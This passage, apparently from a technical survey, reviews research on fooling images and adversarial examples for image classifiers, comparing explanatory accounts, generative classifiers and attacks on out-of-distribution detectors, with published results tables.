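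In this simplified setting, the linear and features accounts describe the same thing, because the perturbation follows the weights, as in the linear account, and the weights consist of class features. The perturbed noise images resemble fooling images, although the argument does not require the first network to be highly confident about them. The theory also covers perturbations of only a few pixels, which may be relevant to the scattered dots of SPOOF.

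Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found unrecognizable inputs inside ordinary photographs. Starting from a CIFAR-10 image, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the classifier's confidence in its label. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough to keep that confidence at 99%. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier assigns a class with high confidence based on pixels that mean nothing to people.

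A ResNet18 network was 94.8% accurate on images with only 5% of their pixels left, about 51 out of 1,024. This was almost the same as its 95.2% accuracy on whole images, and it was slightly more confident. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the reduced images averaged 19.2%, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, another network needed about 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these often came from the borders. In one pizza image, they came mainly from the plate and the table.

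Carter and colleagues argue that these pixels contain real statistical patterns. They trained new networks on only the 5% subsets, and these networks reached 95.0% accuracy on the matching subsets of test images. That figure probably overstates how informative the pixels are, because a trained classifier chose which ones to keep, and their positions can reveal its prediction. Networks trained on randomly chosen subsets give a fairer indication. They reached 51.3%, so even 5% of the pixels hold substantial information about the class.

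The subsets also transferred poorly to a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights, which classified 25.8% of the first network's subsets correctly. If the confidence came from patterns that every network learns from the data, the second network should have done much better. This result favours the coverage account, in which different networks can behave differently on images that are almost entirely masked.

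### Inputs that training never reached

To see how the coverage account works, suppose one corner pixel is black in every training image. Its weight then has no effect on the training error, so training leaves it at its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. Brightening that corner can therefore change the logits by an arbitrary amount. Real images leave many combinations of pixel values untested in the same way, and a search for fooling images can use all of them.

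The coverage account has more difficulty explaining small perturbations, because changing one unused pixel by 1/255 has little effect. It needs an extra premise, such as that real images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full input space. Training would then leave a great many directions around every image untested, and small effects along them could add up as in the εmn calculation. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) covers the simplest such case, in which the surface is flat. With this premise, the coverage account uses much of the same reasoning as the linear account.

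Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors on photographs with added noise are two forms of the same phenomenon. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error 1% of the time. The boundary must then be 2.33σ from the photograph. A typical noisy version of an ImageNet picture is 388σ away, because the noise affects all 150,528 values, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer than a typical noisy image. A low error rate under random noise is therefore compatible with errors very close to the photograph. The argument applies to noise added to recognizable pictures and does not explain confidence in pure noise.

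Coverage alone also doesn't easily explain why separately trained networks agree on some fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues found that pairs of ImageNet networks gave the same first label to 64.4% of evolved images, but such agreement should be rare if training left the networks' behaviour on fooling images entirely open. Carter's pixel subsets transfer poorly between networks, which fits the coverage explanation better, so whether coverage is enough seems to depend on the kind of image.

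The coverage account's clearest prediction is that defences against small perturbations need not prevent fooling images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that robust learning requires stable predictions around typical data, not necessarily throughout the input space. A classifier could meet that goal perfectly and still classify random noise with high confidence.

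### Whether a cure for one failure helps with the other

Hein and colleagues also measured ACET's confidence on perturbed test images, which were not used in its training. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates ordinary test images from perturbed ones.

| Training set | Mean confidence, normal training | Mean confidence, ACET | AUROC, normal training | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
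| MNIST | 0.999 | 0.854 | 0.358 | 0.692 |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.034 | 0.512 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.863 | 0.010 | 0.267 |

The effect was large on SVHN, but on CIFAR-100 a perturbed image still usually got a higher confidence than an ordinary one. CEDA, which trains on noise without searching nearby for the worst inputs, left mean confidence at 0.987 or more on all four datasets. So training for low confidence on noise was not enough to lower confidence on perturbed images, but making the network less sensitive to small changes around noise helped to some extent. This favours the linear account, because it suggests that both failures involve excessive sensitivity to many small changes. Hein and colleagues offer an explanation closer to the coverage account, that adversarial examples lie near the surface of real images but not on it. Neither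 explanation predicts such a large difference between SVHN and CIFAR-100.

RBF networks are stronger evidence for a common cause, because their confidence is low on both kinds of input without any special training. Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF network made no confident errors on Gaussian noise. It misclassified 55.4% of digits altered with the fast gradient sign method, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network. Both the linear account and the coverage account predict this result. On the coverage account, confidence stays low in untested regions because an RBF unit responds only near particular points.

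A perturbed digit still has a correct label, and the RBF network missed it more than half the time. In *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018) accept that such errors happen and let the network reject inputs. Their network extracts features from the image, measures their distance to each class, and rejects the input if even the smallest distance is above a threshold. On MNIST, it resisted several attacks and remained accurate, though slightly less so. They acknowledge that the feature extractor could map an input that should be rejected to a point near one of the classes. A fooling image would have to exploit this to succeed.

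Adversarial training allows the opposite test because it targets small perturbations but not unrecognizable inputs. Carter and colleagues applied their masking procedure to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and again found meaningless pixel subsets that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. This counts against the simplest version of the features account, in which removing non-robust features would remove both failures. The result is consistent with the coverage account, because masking 95% of an image changes it far more than any perturbation used in adversarial training.

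The most complete comparison is by Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*. Their method, RATIO, minimizes

E[max L(y, z)] + λ · E[max L(uniform, u)]

where L is the loss for a given target. The first term is adversarial training, with z as the worst image near a training image and y as its correct label. The second is the outlier part of ACET, with u as the worst image near an outlier, but the outliers are photographs instead of noise.

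The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. For accuracy under attack, the attack can change each image by a norm of up to 0.5. The last column shows how well the model's confidence separates test images from outliers after a search has changed each outlier, within a norm of 1, to raise the confidence as far as possible.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUROC, ordinary outliers | AUROC, optimized outliers |
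|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.965 | 0.087 |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.889 | 0.574 |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.950 | 0.843 |

The ACET model was not trained on adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images, yet it classified 52.3% of them correctly. Correct classification is the right response to a perturbed photograph, unlike the drop in confidence that Hein and colleagues measured. Adversarial training also improved detection of optimized outliers, but only to an AUROC of 0.574, slightly better than chance. Outlier Exposure, which does not search for worst-case inputs during training, gave no protection against perturbations.

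ACET helped much less on other datasets. Its accuracy under attack was 28.8% on SVHN, compared with 68.1% for adversarial training, and 6.2% on a restricted version of ImageNet, compared with 47.7%. Yet its AUROC for optimized outliers on SVHN was 0.960. A network can therefore resist fooling images almost completely and remain vulnerable to small perturbations, which would be hard to explain if both failures had a single cause.

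Training against both failures produced a mutual benefit. With the same limit on changes to the training images, RATIO was more accurate under attack than adversarial training alone on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 6.3 percentage points. Augustin and colleagues explain that both terms teach the network to keep its output constant under small changes, so each supplies extra examples for the other. This fits the shared sensitivity in the linear account, while the need for outliers in the training set fits the coverage account.

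Augustin and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training by starting from an outlier and changing it to raise the network's confidence in one class. Recognizable features of that class appeared with both networks, but the adversarially trained network was already highly confident before the features were strong, while the RATIO network's confidence usually rose only once they were visible. These searches started from photographs and stayed within a limited distance of them, so they don't show how the RATIO network would respond to a search like SPOOF, which starts from a black image and has no such limit.

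## Whether generative models are harder to fool

Outlier training requires examples of rubbish, and a search can use kinds that the training left out. A generative model, which models the images themselves, might avoid this problem because it would not need examples of everything it should reject. This idea underlies the leading hypothesis of Nguyen and colleagues, that fooling images lie in the large part of a class's region that contains no photographs. The probability of an image there, p(x), should be low enough to discount the label.

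### Bayes' rule and improbable images

A generative classifier usually estimates p(x|y), which is how likely an image is within each class, and gets the label probabilities from Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y)p(y) / p(x), where p(x) = Σⱼ p(x|j)p(j)

Here p(y) is how common class y is.

Suppose "baseball" and "starfish" are the only classes and are equally common. For a photograph of a baseball, p(x|y) is 10⁻¹⁰ for "baseball" and 10⁻¹⁴ for "starfish". For an image of red stitching, the values are 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁻⁵⁴. Both ratios are 10,000 to 1, so Bayes' rule gives "baseball" a probability of 99.99% for each image. But p(x) is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the photograph and 5 × 10⁻⁵¹ for the stitching.

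Estimating p(x|y) is not enough to prevent fooling, because Bayes' rule cancels any factor shared by all the class likelihoods, just as softmax cancels any constant added to all the logits. The hypothesis holds only if p(x) is low for fooling images and the classifier lowers its confidence when p(x) is low.

The earliest evidence, from Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, concerns small perturbations. They tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), a generative model that classifies MNIST digits without a separate discriminative classifier on top. Its error rate was 0.88% on ordinary digits and 97.5% on digits altered with the fast gradient sign method, worse than the maxout network's 89.4%. They concluded that being generative does not by itself make a model resistant, though some other form of generative training might. The result does not settle whether generative models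 resist fooling images. Goodfellow and colleagues report error rates, but not whether p(x) was lower for the altered digits.

### Higher likelihoods for house numbers than for training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether generative models assign a low likelihood, p(x), to unfamiliar images. They mainly used Glow, which converts an image into a list of numbers through reversible steps and can therefore calculate p(x) exactly. They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image. The table shows results for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

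| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| Plain grey | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

Glow, a generative model, gave house numbers higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images on which it was trained. The gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 test images averaged 1.075 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values, or a factor of about 10⁹⁹⁴ in p(x). Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, had the same problem. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it gave them higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

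These results suggest that a minimum likelihood would reject some fooling images and accept others. Static would be easy to reject, as Nguyen and colleagues expected. A plain grey image would pass any minimum low enough to accept photographs, and a plain image with a few altered pixels might pass too. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on small pictures of clothing, a black image scored 0.339 bits and the clothing test images 2.958, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. SPOOF's nearly black images might therefore pass, although each scattered dot would lower their likelihood.

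### Low contrast and typical samples

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the house-number result by the variance of the pixel values. Suppose a model gives each value a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant, log p(x) is then −½ Σᵢ xᵢ². Images with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 average −0.5 per value, and images with the same mean but a variance of 0.8 average −0.4. Over 3,072 values, the lower-contrast images average about 307 higher in log p(x), even though the model fits the other images perfectly.

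For a simplified version of Glow, they used a second-order approximation to estimate the average lead of house numbers over CIFAR-10 images:

(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²) / 2σ²

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds that of the house numbers in the red, green and blue channels. The α terms depend on the model's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian distribution inside the model. Because the squared terms cannot be negative, no choice of weights gives the CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than the house numbers. The approximation is crude and assumes that both collections have the same average pixel values, but an experiment supports it. Moving the pixel values of either collection towards mid-grey raised its likelihood.

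Likelihood also depends on how simple an image is. The total number of bits is roughly the file size that an ideal compressor based on the model would produce, and a plain image compresses much better than a detailed photograph of a dog. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the models capture such low-level statistics rather than what an image shows.

A further problem, illustrated by the grey image, is that even a perfect model can assign a very high likelihood to an image outside the typical set, the region where samples actually fall. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 values, p(x) is highest at zero, where it is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than for an average sample. Yet the distance of samples from zero is nearly always between 53 and 58, because there is vastly more space at that distance than close to the centre.

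### Corrections to the likelihood and their limits

A typicality test rejects an image if its likelihood is too far above or below the training average, so it would reject both the plain grey image and the noise. Nalisnick and others proposed such a test in 2019, but the same work includes unfamiliar datasets whose likelihoods are indistinguishable from those of the training data.

Someone could also construct an unrecognizable image with an ordinary likelihood. If each region contributes bits in proportion to its area, a grey image with noise over 19% of its surface would average about 0.81 × 0.589 + 0.19 × 15.773 = 3.47 bits per dimension, almost exactly the average for CIFAR-10 test images. This is a rough estimate, but it shows why a single total is easy to match.

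A likelihood ratio divides p(x) by the likelihood from a second model, which describes images in general. If plainness raises both likelihoods by the same factor, the ratio cancels its effect. Meinke and Hein's certified classifier uses this idea in comparing p_in with p_out. A related correction adjusts for the image's file size after ordinary compression. These methods work only as well as the comparison captures the irrelevant statistics, and someone can search for images on which it fails.

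Hendrycks and colleagues reduced the house-number problem by including outliers in the generative model's training, but this brings back the difficulty of choosing the outliers.

### One generative model for each digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier that does lower its confidence when an image is improbable. They trained ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. Each contains a generator that turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z). To classify an image x, the program looks for the z that best reproduces it with each generator. It tries 8,000 random lists and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. Apart from a constant, the score for a digit is

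−‖G(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − (a penalty for unusual z)

where σ sets how much a mismatch counts. An image can therefore score well only if it is close to something that one of the generators can draw.

Schott and colleagues noticed that ordinary Bayesian classification could still give near certainty far from the data, because the best of ten terrible scores may be much better than the rest. They added a constant η to each class:

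p(y|x) = (exp(αℓᵧ) + η) / Σⱼ (exp(αℓⱼ) + η)

Here ℓᵧ is the score for digit y and α is a learned scale. If η is 0.01, the best digit's exponential is 1, and the other nine are close to zero, the confidence is 1.01/1.10, or 92%. If all the exponentials are a million times smaller, the confidence drops to about 10%. Without η, it would be close to 100% in both cases.

They then started from noise and followed the gradient until a model gave a chosen digit at least 90% confidence. An ordinary convolutional network and an adversarially trained one both did so for unrecognizable images, but the new model did not give such images high confidence. Adding the same constant to ordinary networks did not help, presumably because a search can raise their logits without making the image look like a digit.

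This is direct but limited evidence for the hypothesis. The paper shows examples for the digit 1 and gives no success rates. Schott and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's structure prevents ordinary gradient calculations, which might give it an unfair advantage when it is attacked.

They tested small perturbations much more thoroughly. The table shows accuracy against the strongest combination of attacks under three limits. The binary version first rounds every pixel to black or white.

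| Model | Unaltered digits | Change with norm up to 1.5 | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Ten autoencoders | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Ten autoencoders, binary version | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The generative classifiers resisted a wider range of attacks than the adversarially trained network, which did best only under the limit used in its training. However, a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of ordinary test images correctly.

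### Classifiers reread as energy-based models

An ordinary classifier's logits can also define a generative model. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, start from the fact that softmax discards the overall level of the logits. They use that level to represent how likely the image is:

p(x, y) = exp(zᵧ) / Z and p(x) = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is impractical to calculate, but because it is the same for every image, it cancels when we compare two. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the usual softmax. Logits of (10, 5, 0) and (−100, −105, −110) still produce the same label probabilities, but the second image is now about 10⁴⁸ times less likely.

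Ordinary training does not make the level of the logits match the distribution of images, so Grathwohl and colleagues trained a network to both classify images and model their distribution. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) learns the labels in the usual way. At each training step, it also generates images by following the gradient of log p(x) with a little added noise, then lowers p(x) for those images and raises it for real ones. ACET similarly searches for inputs with misleadingly high scores and trains the network to lower those scores. But JEM's search has no fixed distance limit, and 95% of the time it starts from an image generated earlier rather than from noise.

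Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and altered it to raise the probability of "car" above 90%. The ordinary network gave this confidence to shapeless noise, and an adversarially trained network gave it to images with some structure that still looked unrealistic. The images produced with JEM had visible features of cars. The search used only p(y|x), with no threshold on p(x), so generative training had changed the label probabilities themselves. However, the test covers only one class, and it starts from noise similar to that used to start the searches in JEM's own training. A search from a black image, like SPOOF's, might give a different result.

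JEM's likelihoods were less effective at detecting ordinary unfamiliar images. The table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Model and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| JEM, likelihood | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
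| JEM, gradient size | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

JEM avoided the reversal seen in Glow, but its confidence was a better guide than its likelihood on all three collections. The score in the last row treats a large gradient of log p(x) as a warning, because Grathwohl and colleagues expected log p(x) to change rapidly around images outside the typical set. The score worked fairly well for JEM, but the reasoning behind it fails in the Gaussian example. The gradient there is zero at the most likely point, so the score would rate that point as the least suspicious even though it lies outside the typical set.

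Grathwohl and colleagues also report that JEM's training regularly diverged and that they had to restart it with different settings. JEM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for a standard network.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

By 2023 researchers had much better generative models of photographs. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, and some versions also take a class label as input. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned such a model into a classifier. They add noise to an image at many strengths, ask the model to predict the noise under each label, and calculate the average weighted error eᵧ for label y. The label probabilities are

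p(y|x) = exp(−eᵧ) / Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ)

The classifier chooses the label that gives the smallest error. Chen and colleagues also tested a version called the Robust Diffusion Classifier, which first changes each pixel value by up to 8/255, without using a label, to make the image more likely. The table gives accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, produced the perturbations.

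| Classifier | Unaltered images | Each value changed by up to 8/255 | Change with norm up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| SBGC (an earlier generative classifier) | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |

Grathwohl and colleagues had described JEM's robustness as considerable, but JEM shows little robustness in these results. SBGC's score of zero also confirms Goodfellow's conclusion that being generative is not enough to make a model robust. The Robust Diffusion Classifier did better than the adversarially trained network in the table, though another network trained specifically for the limit in the last column reached 84.8%.

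Chen and colleagues derived how an ideal diffusion classifier would behave and found that it classified 100% of perturbed images correctly. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the ideal model was fitted to both the training images and the test images. Each perturbed image is therefore very close to an original that the model has effectively stored.

Stronger attacks have reduced the reported robustness of DiffPure, a related defence that uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations and then passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues calculated DiffPure's gradients exactly and lowered its accuracy under attack from the reported 71.3% to 44.5%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that a simpler repeated gradient attack was more effective than AutoAttack against this kind of defence.

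The Robust Diffusion Classifier has no separate discriminative classifier, so those results do not carry over directly. Chen and colleagues used exact gradients to attack a version with one cleaning step, and its accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 69.9% under an approximate attack. They had too little memory to repeat the exact attack on the main version, which uses five steps. Mei, Dong and Xu (2024), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, note that the computation diffusion-based defences require makes full evaluation under strong attacks difficult. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports that a classifier built from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, resisted AutoAttack even without training for robustness.

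All these tests use small perturbations, so good results do not guarantee resistance to fooling images. The diffusion classifier takes a softmax of the negative errors, so it too discards their overall level. An image with large errors under every label could still receive a near-certain prediction. The cleaning steps would not prevent this, because a change of 8/255 per value is far too small to turn static into a photograph.

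### Generative classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Tests of newer generative classifiers on noise or optimized nonsense seem to be rare. The clearest are still those by Schott and Grathwohl, from 2018 and 2019. Gupta and colleagues used only discriminative classifiers in their 2025 experiments, and they describe the behaviour of modern models on deliberately unrecognizable inputs as largely unexplored.

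Other work on generative classifiers has had different aims. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) builds one from an autoregressive model, which generates an image in a sequence of steps. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) concerns classifiers that rely on misleading cues in ordinary data. Adversarial training remains the usual defense against small perturbations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's images and internal features to improve that training, partly because this adds no computation when the classifier is in use.

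The nearest recent evidence on p(x) comes from *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025), which treats trucks as the unfamiliar class in CIFAR-10. A diffusion model estimated each image's likelihood using the label a classifier predicted for it. Trucks that the classifier labelled overconfidently still had much lower likelihoods than images it labelled correctly and confidently. This is what Nguyen and colleagues hoped for, but the images were ordinary photographs of real objects, and no search had optimized them to deceive the diffusion model.

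A stricter test would search for images that the model classifies with high confidence and assigns an ordinary likelihood. Chen and colleagues tried a similar combined attack limited to small perturbations, and it was no more effective than their standard attack. Without that limit, the search could start from static or a black image. If it found images that people could not recognize, modelling p(x) would not have solved the problem.

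## Inputs crafted to fool out-of-distribution detectors

The likelihood p(x) is one of many scores that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can use to decide whether to trust a classifier's label. The detector accepts the label only if the score S(x), which is high for familiar inputs, is at least a threshold τ. To fool this system, an image must get both a confident label and a score of at least τ.

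### Scores from an existing classifier

The most common detectors calculate S(x) from a classifier that someone has already trained. The baseline is still the confidence, also known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

S(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x)

ODIN, from 2017, divides the logits by a large constant T before softmax. It also moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence, then uses the confidence of the altered image:

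x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log maxₖ pₖ(x; T)) and S(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x̃; T)

This step uses the fast gradient sign method to raise the predicted class's score instead of lowering it. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) explain in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that the step tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of outliers.

The energy score of Liu and colleagues measures the overall level of the logits:

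S(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Other scores use the features φ(x), the values in the layer just before the logits. The Mahalanobis score measures how far these are from the average features μₖ of the nearest class:

S(x) = −minₖ (φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)

Here the matrix Σ describes how the training features vary around their class averages. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features vary little. If two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the distance for the first and 4 for the second. A relative version subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images.

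A nearest-neighbour score is −‖φ(x) − φ(x₍ₘ₎)‖, where x₍ₘ₎ is the m-th closest training image. It makes no assumption about the shape of a class.

### Measuring how well a detector works

Suppose a detector scores 20 familiar images and five outliers. Ten of the familiar images score 0.9, nine score 0.7 and one scores 0.3. The outliers score 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The familiar image has the higher score in 88 of the 100 possible pairs of a familiar image and an outlier, so the AUROC is 0.88.

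The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar images. Of the five outliers, only the one with a score of 0.8 also passes, so the FPR95 is 20%. The false alarm rate that Hendrycks and colleagues reported instead treats outliers as the positives and familiar images as the negatives.

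If someone altered the five outliers so that they all scored 0.95, the AUROC would fall to 0 and the FPR95 would rise to 100%. An AUROC below 0.5 means outliers usually score higher than familiar images.

### OpenMax and the fooling images of 2014

Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax partly to reject Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images. It adds an "unknown" class to softmax without training on outliers. The method relies on related classes responding together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, but a search for a fooling image usually raises one class's probability without reproducing this pattern.

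For each class k, OpenMax stores the average logits of the training images that the network classifies correctly. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the 20 largest distances between those images and their average. The result is a function Fₖ(d) that is near 0 for ordinary distances and approaches 1 for unusually large ones. For a new image, OpenMax revises the ten highest logits and transfers what it removes to the unknown class:

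z′ₖ = zₖ(1 − rₖFₖ(dₖ)) and z′ᵤₙₖₙₒᵥᵥₙ = Σₖ zₖrₖFₖ(dₖ)

Here dₖ is the distance from the image's logits to the class average, and rₖ falls from 0.9 for the top class to 0 for the tenth. If the top logit is 10 and Fₖ is 0.8, the class loses 7.2 and keeps 2.8, so "unknown" scores higher. The printed pseudocode has 1 − Fₖ in place of Fₖ, which would penalize the most typical images, but the paper's explanation shows that Fₖ is intended. OpenMax also rejects an image if its highest probability is below a threshold.

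Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with AlexNet on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs from classes that ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 of the fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best confidence threshold, and 9,847 more than the network without any rejection.

Those fooling images came from searches against ordinary softmax networks, so the test shows little about a search that targets OpenMax. Bendale and Boult expected such a search to be much harder, because it would have to keep the relative scores of 999 other classes. They hoped that any image meeting these conditions would also look right to people.

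In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) soon found that this hope was too optimistic. They altered images to minimize ½‖t − z(x)‖², where z(x) is the list of logits and t is a target list. They used GoogLeNet and started from eight photographs, two of the 2014 fooling images, and two images of uniform noise. From each starting image, they tried to reach nearly every ImageNet class.

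When the target logits t were 100 for the chosen class and −100 for all the others, the attack on OpenMax reached between 64.5% and 91.0% of the classes, depending on the starting image. When t was the class average that OpenMax uses, the attack reached at least 94.7%. The altered noise still looked like noise, with an average similarity to the original of 0.999, where 1 means identical. Bendale and Boult had proved that OpenMax limits the risk of labelling inputs far from the training data, but their theorem is about distance between logits, and an image of noise can have the logits of a typical goldfish image.

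The attack stopped as soon as the chosen class had the highest probability, which was only 28.9% in one published example. Rozsa and colleagues also left out the OpenMax step that rejects low-probability predictions. Their results therefore show that a search can get past the unknown class, but not that it can do so with high confidence.

### Attacks that target the detector's score

An attack on a detector can start from either kind of input. For an outlier x, the attacker looks for the change

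δ = arg max S(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and for a familiar image, the change that makes the score as low as possible. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small gradient steps and moves the image back whenever the total change exceeds the limit. A successful attack on familiar images causes false alarms, while one on outliers gets them accepted.

An outlier that the detector accepts still looks to a person like none of the classifier's classes. If the classifier also labels it with high confidence, it is a fooling image, even though the attacker changed it only slightly. Without the limit ε on the change, the attack becomes an ordinary search for fooling images with the detector's score S(x) added to the objective.

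In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) systematically studied outliers altered to get a chosen label. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.53 on unaltered outliers and 1.00 on altered ones. Two detectors, ODIN and a method by Lee and colleagues that trains on generated outliers, detected close to 85% of unaltered outliers. The attack succeeded against ODIN on 81.6% of a set of internet photographs, with an average confidence of 0.97, and against Lee and colleagues' method on 47.1% of images from another collection.

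Defences designed for small perturbations also worked less well on outliers. Against an adversarially trained classifier, the attack produced its chosen label for 22.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images but for 87.9% of Gaussian noise images, with an average confidence of 0.86 on the noise. The attack succeeded less often against a classifier with provable robustness around familiar images, producing its chosen label for 29.1% of noise images with an average confidence of 0.32. But that classifier was 66.2% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 95.1% for a larger undefended network.

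Sehwag and colleagues also attacked a commercial content-moderation service without access to its weights. They estimated gradients from the service's outputs and used them to make it label harmless pictures as objectionable with high confidence.

### Strong near-outlier detectors and a change of 1/255

Large pretrained networks greatly improved the detection of near outliers, which resemble the familiar images in everything but class. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked detectors that used a vision transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The outliers were CIFAR-10 images. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.980, above a human benchmark of about 0.96.

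The table shows AUROC before and after an attack that changed each pixel value of 128 outliers by at most 1/255. The detector in the last row uses CLIP, which compares each image with the names of the familiar and unfamiliar classes and needs no training on either dataset.

| Score | No attack | Outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
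| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP with class names | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

Detectors that were better at spotting ordinary outliers were evidently not more resistant to attack. The relative score was the most resistant, and averaging it over two networks raised the AUROC under attack to 0.786 in a related test. Its advantage was much smaller for house numbers, where its AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.432.

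These figures depend heavily on whether the attacker changes the picture before or after it is enlarged. The transformer needs images of 384 by 384 pixels, so the program first enlarges the small CIFAR pictures, and the attack changed the 442,368 values of the enlarged version. When Fort allowed changes only to the 3,072 values of the original picture, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell only from 0.980 to 0.931. This fits the linear account of adversarial examples, in which many tiny changes do more damage than a few. An attacker who can submit only small pictures would need a larger ε to do the same damage.

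### Adversarial training with outliers

The usual defense is to train the detector on such attacks. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced ALOE, which trains on the worst perturbation it can find for both familiar images and outliers. Its loss has the same two terms as RATIO's, but ALOE limits the change to each pixel value, whereas RATIO limits the norm of the whole change. ATOM, by some of the same researchers, selects informative outliers for training and protects only against attacks on outliers. Neither ALOE nor ATOM comes with a proof of robustness, so the evidence for their protection depends on the quality of the attacks tried so far.

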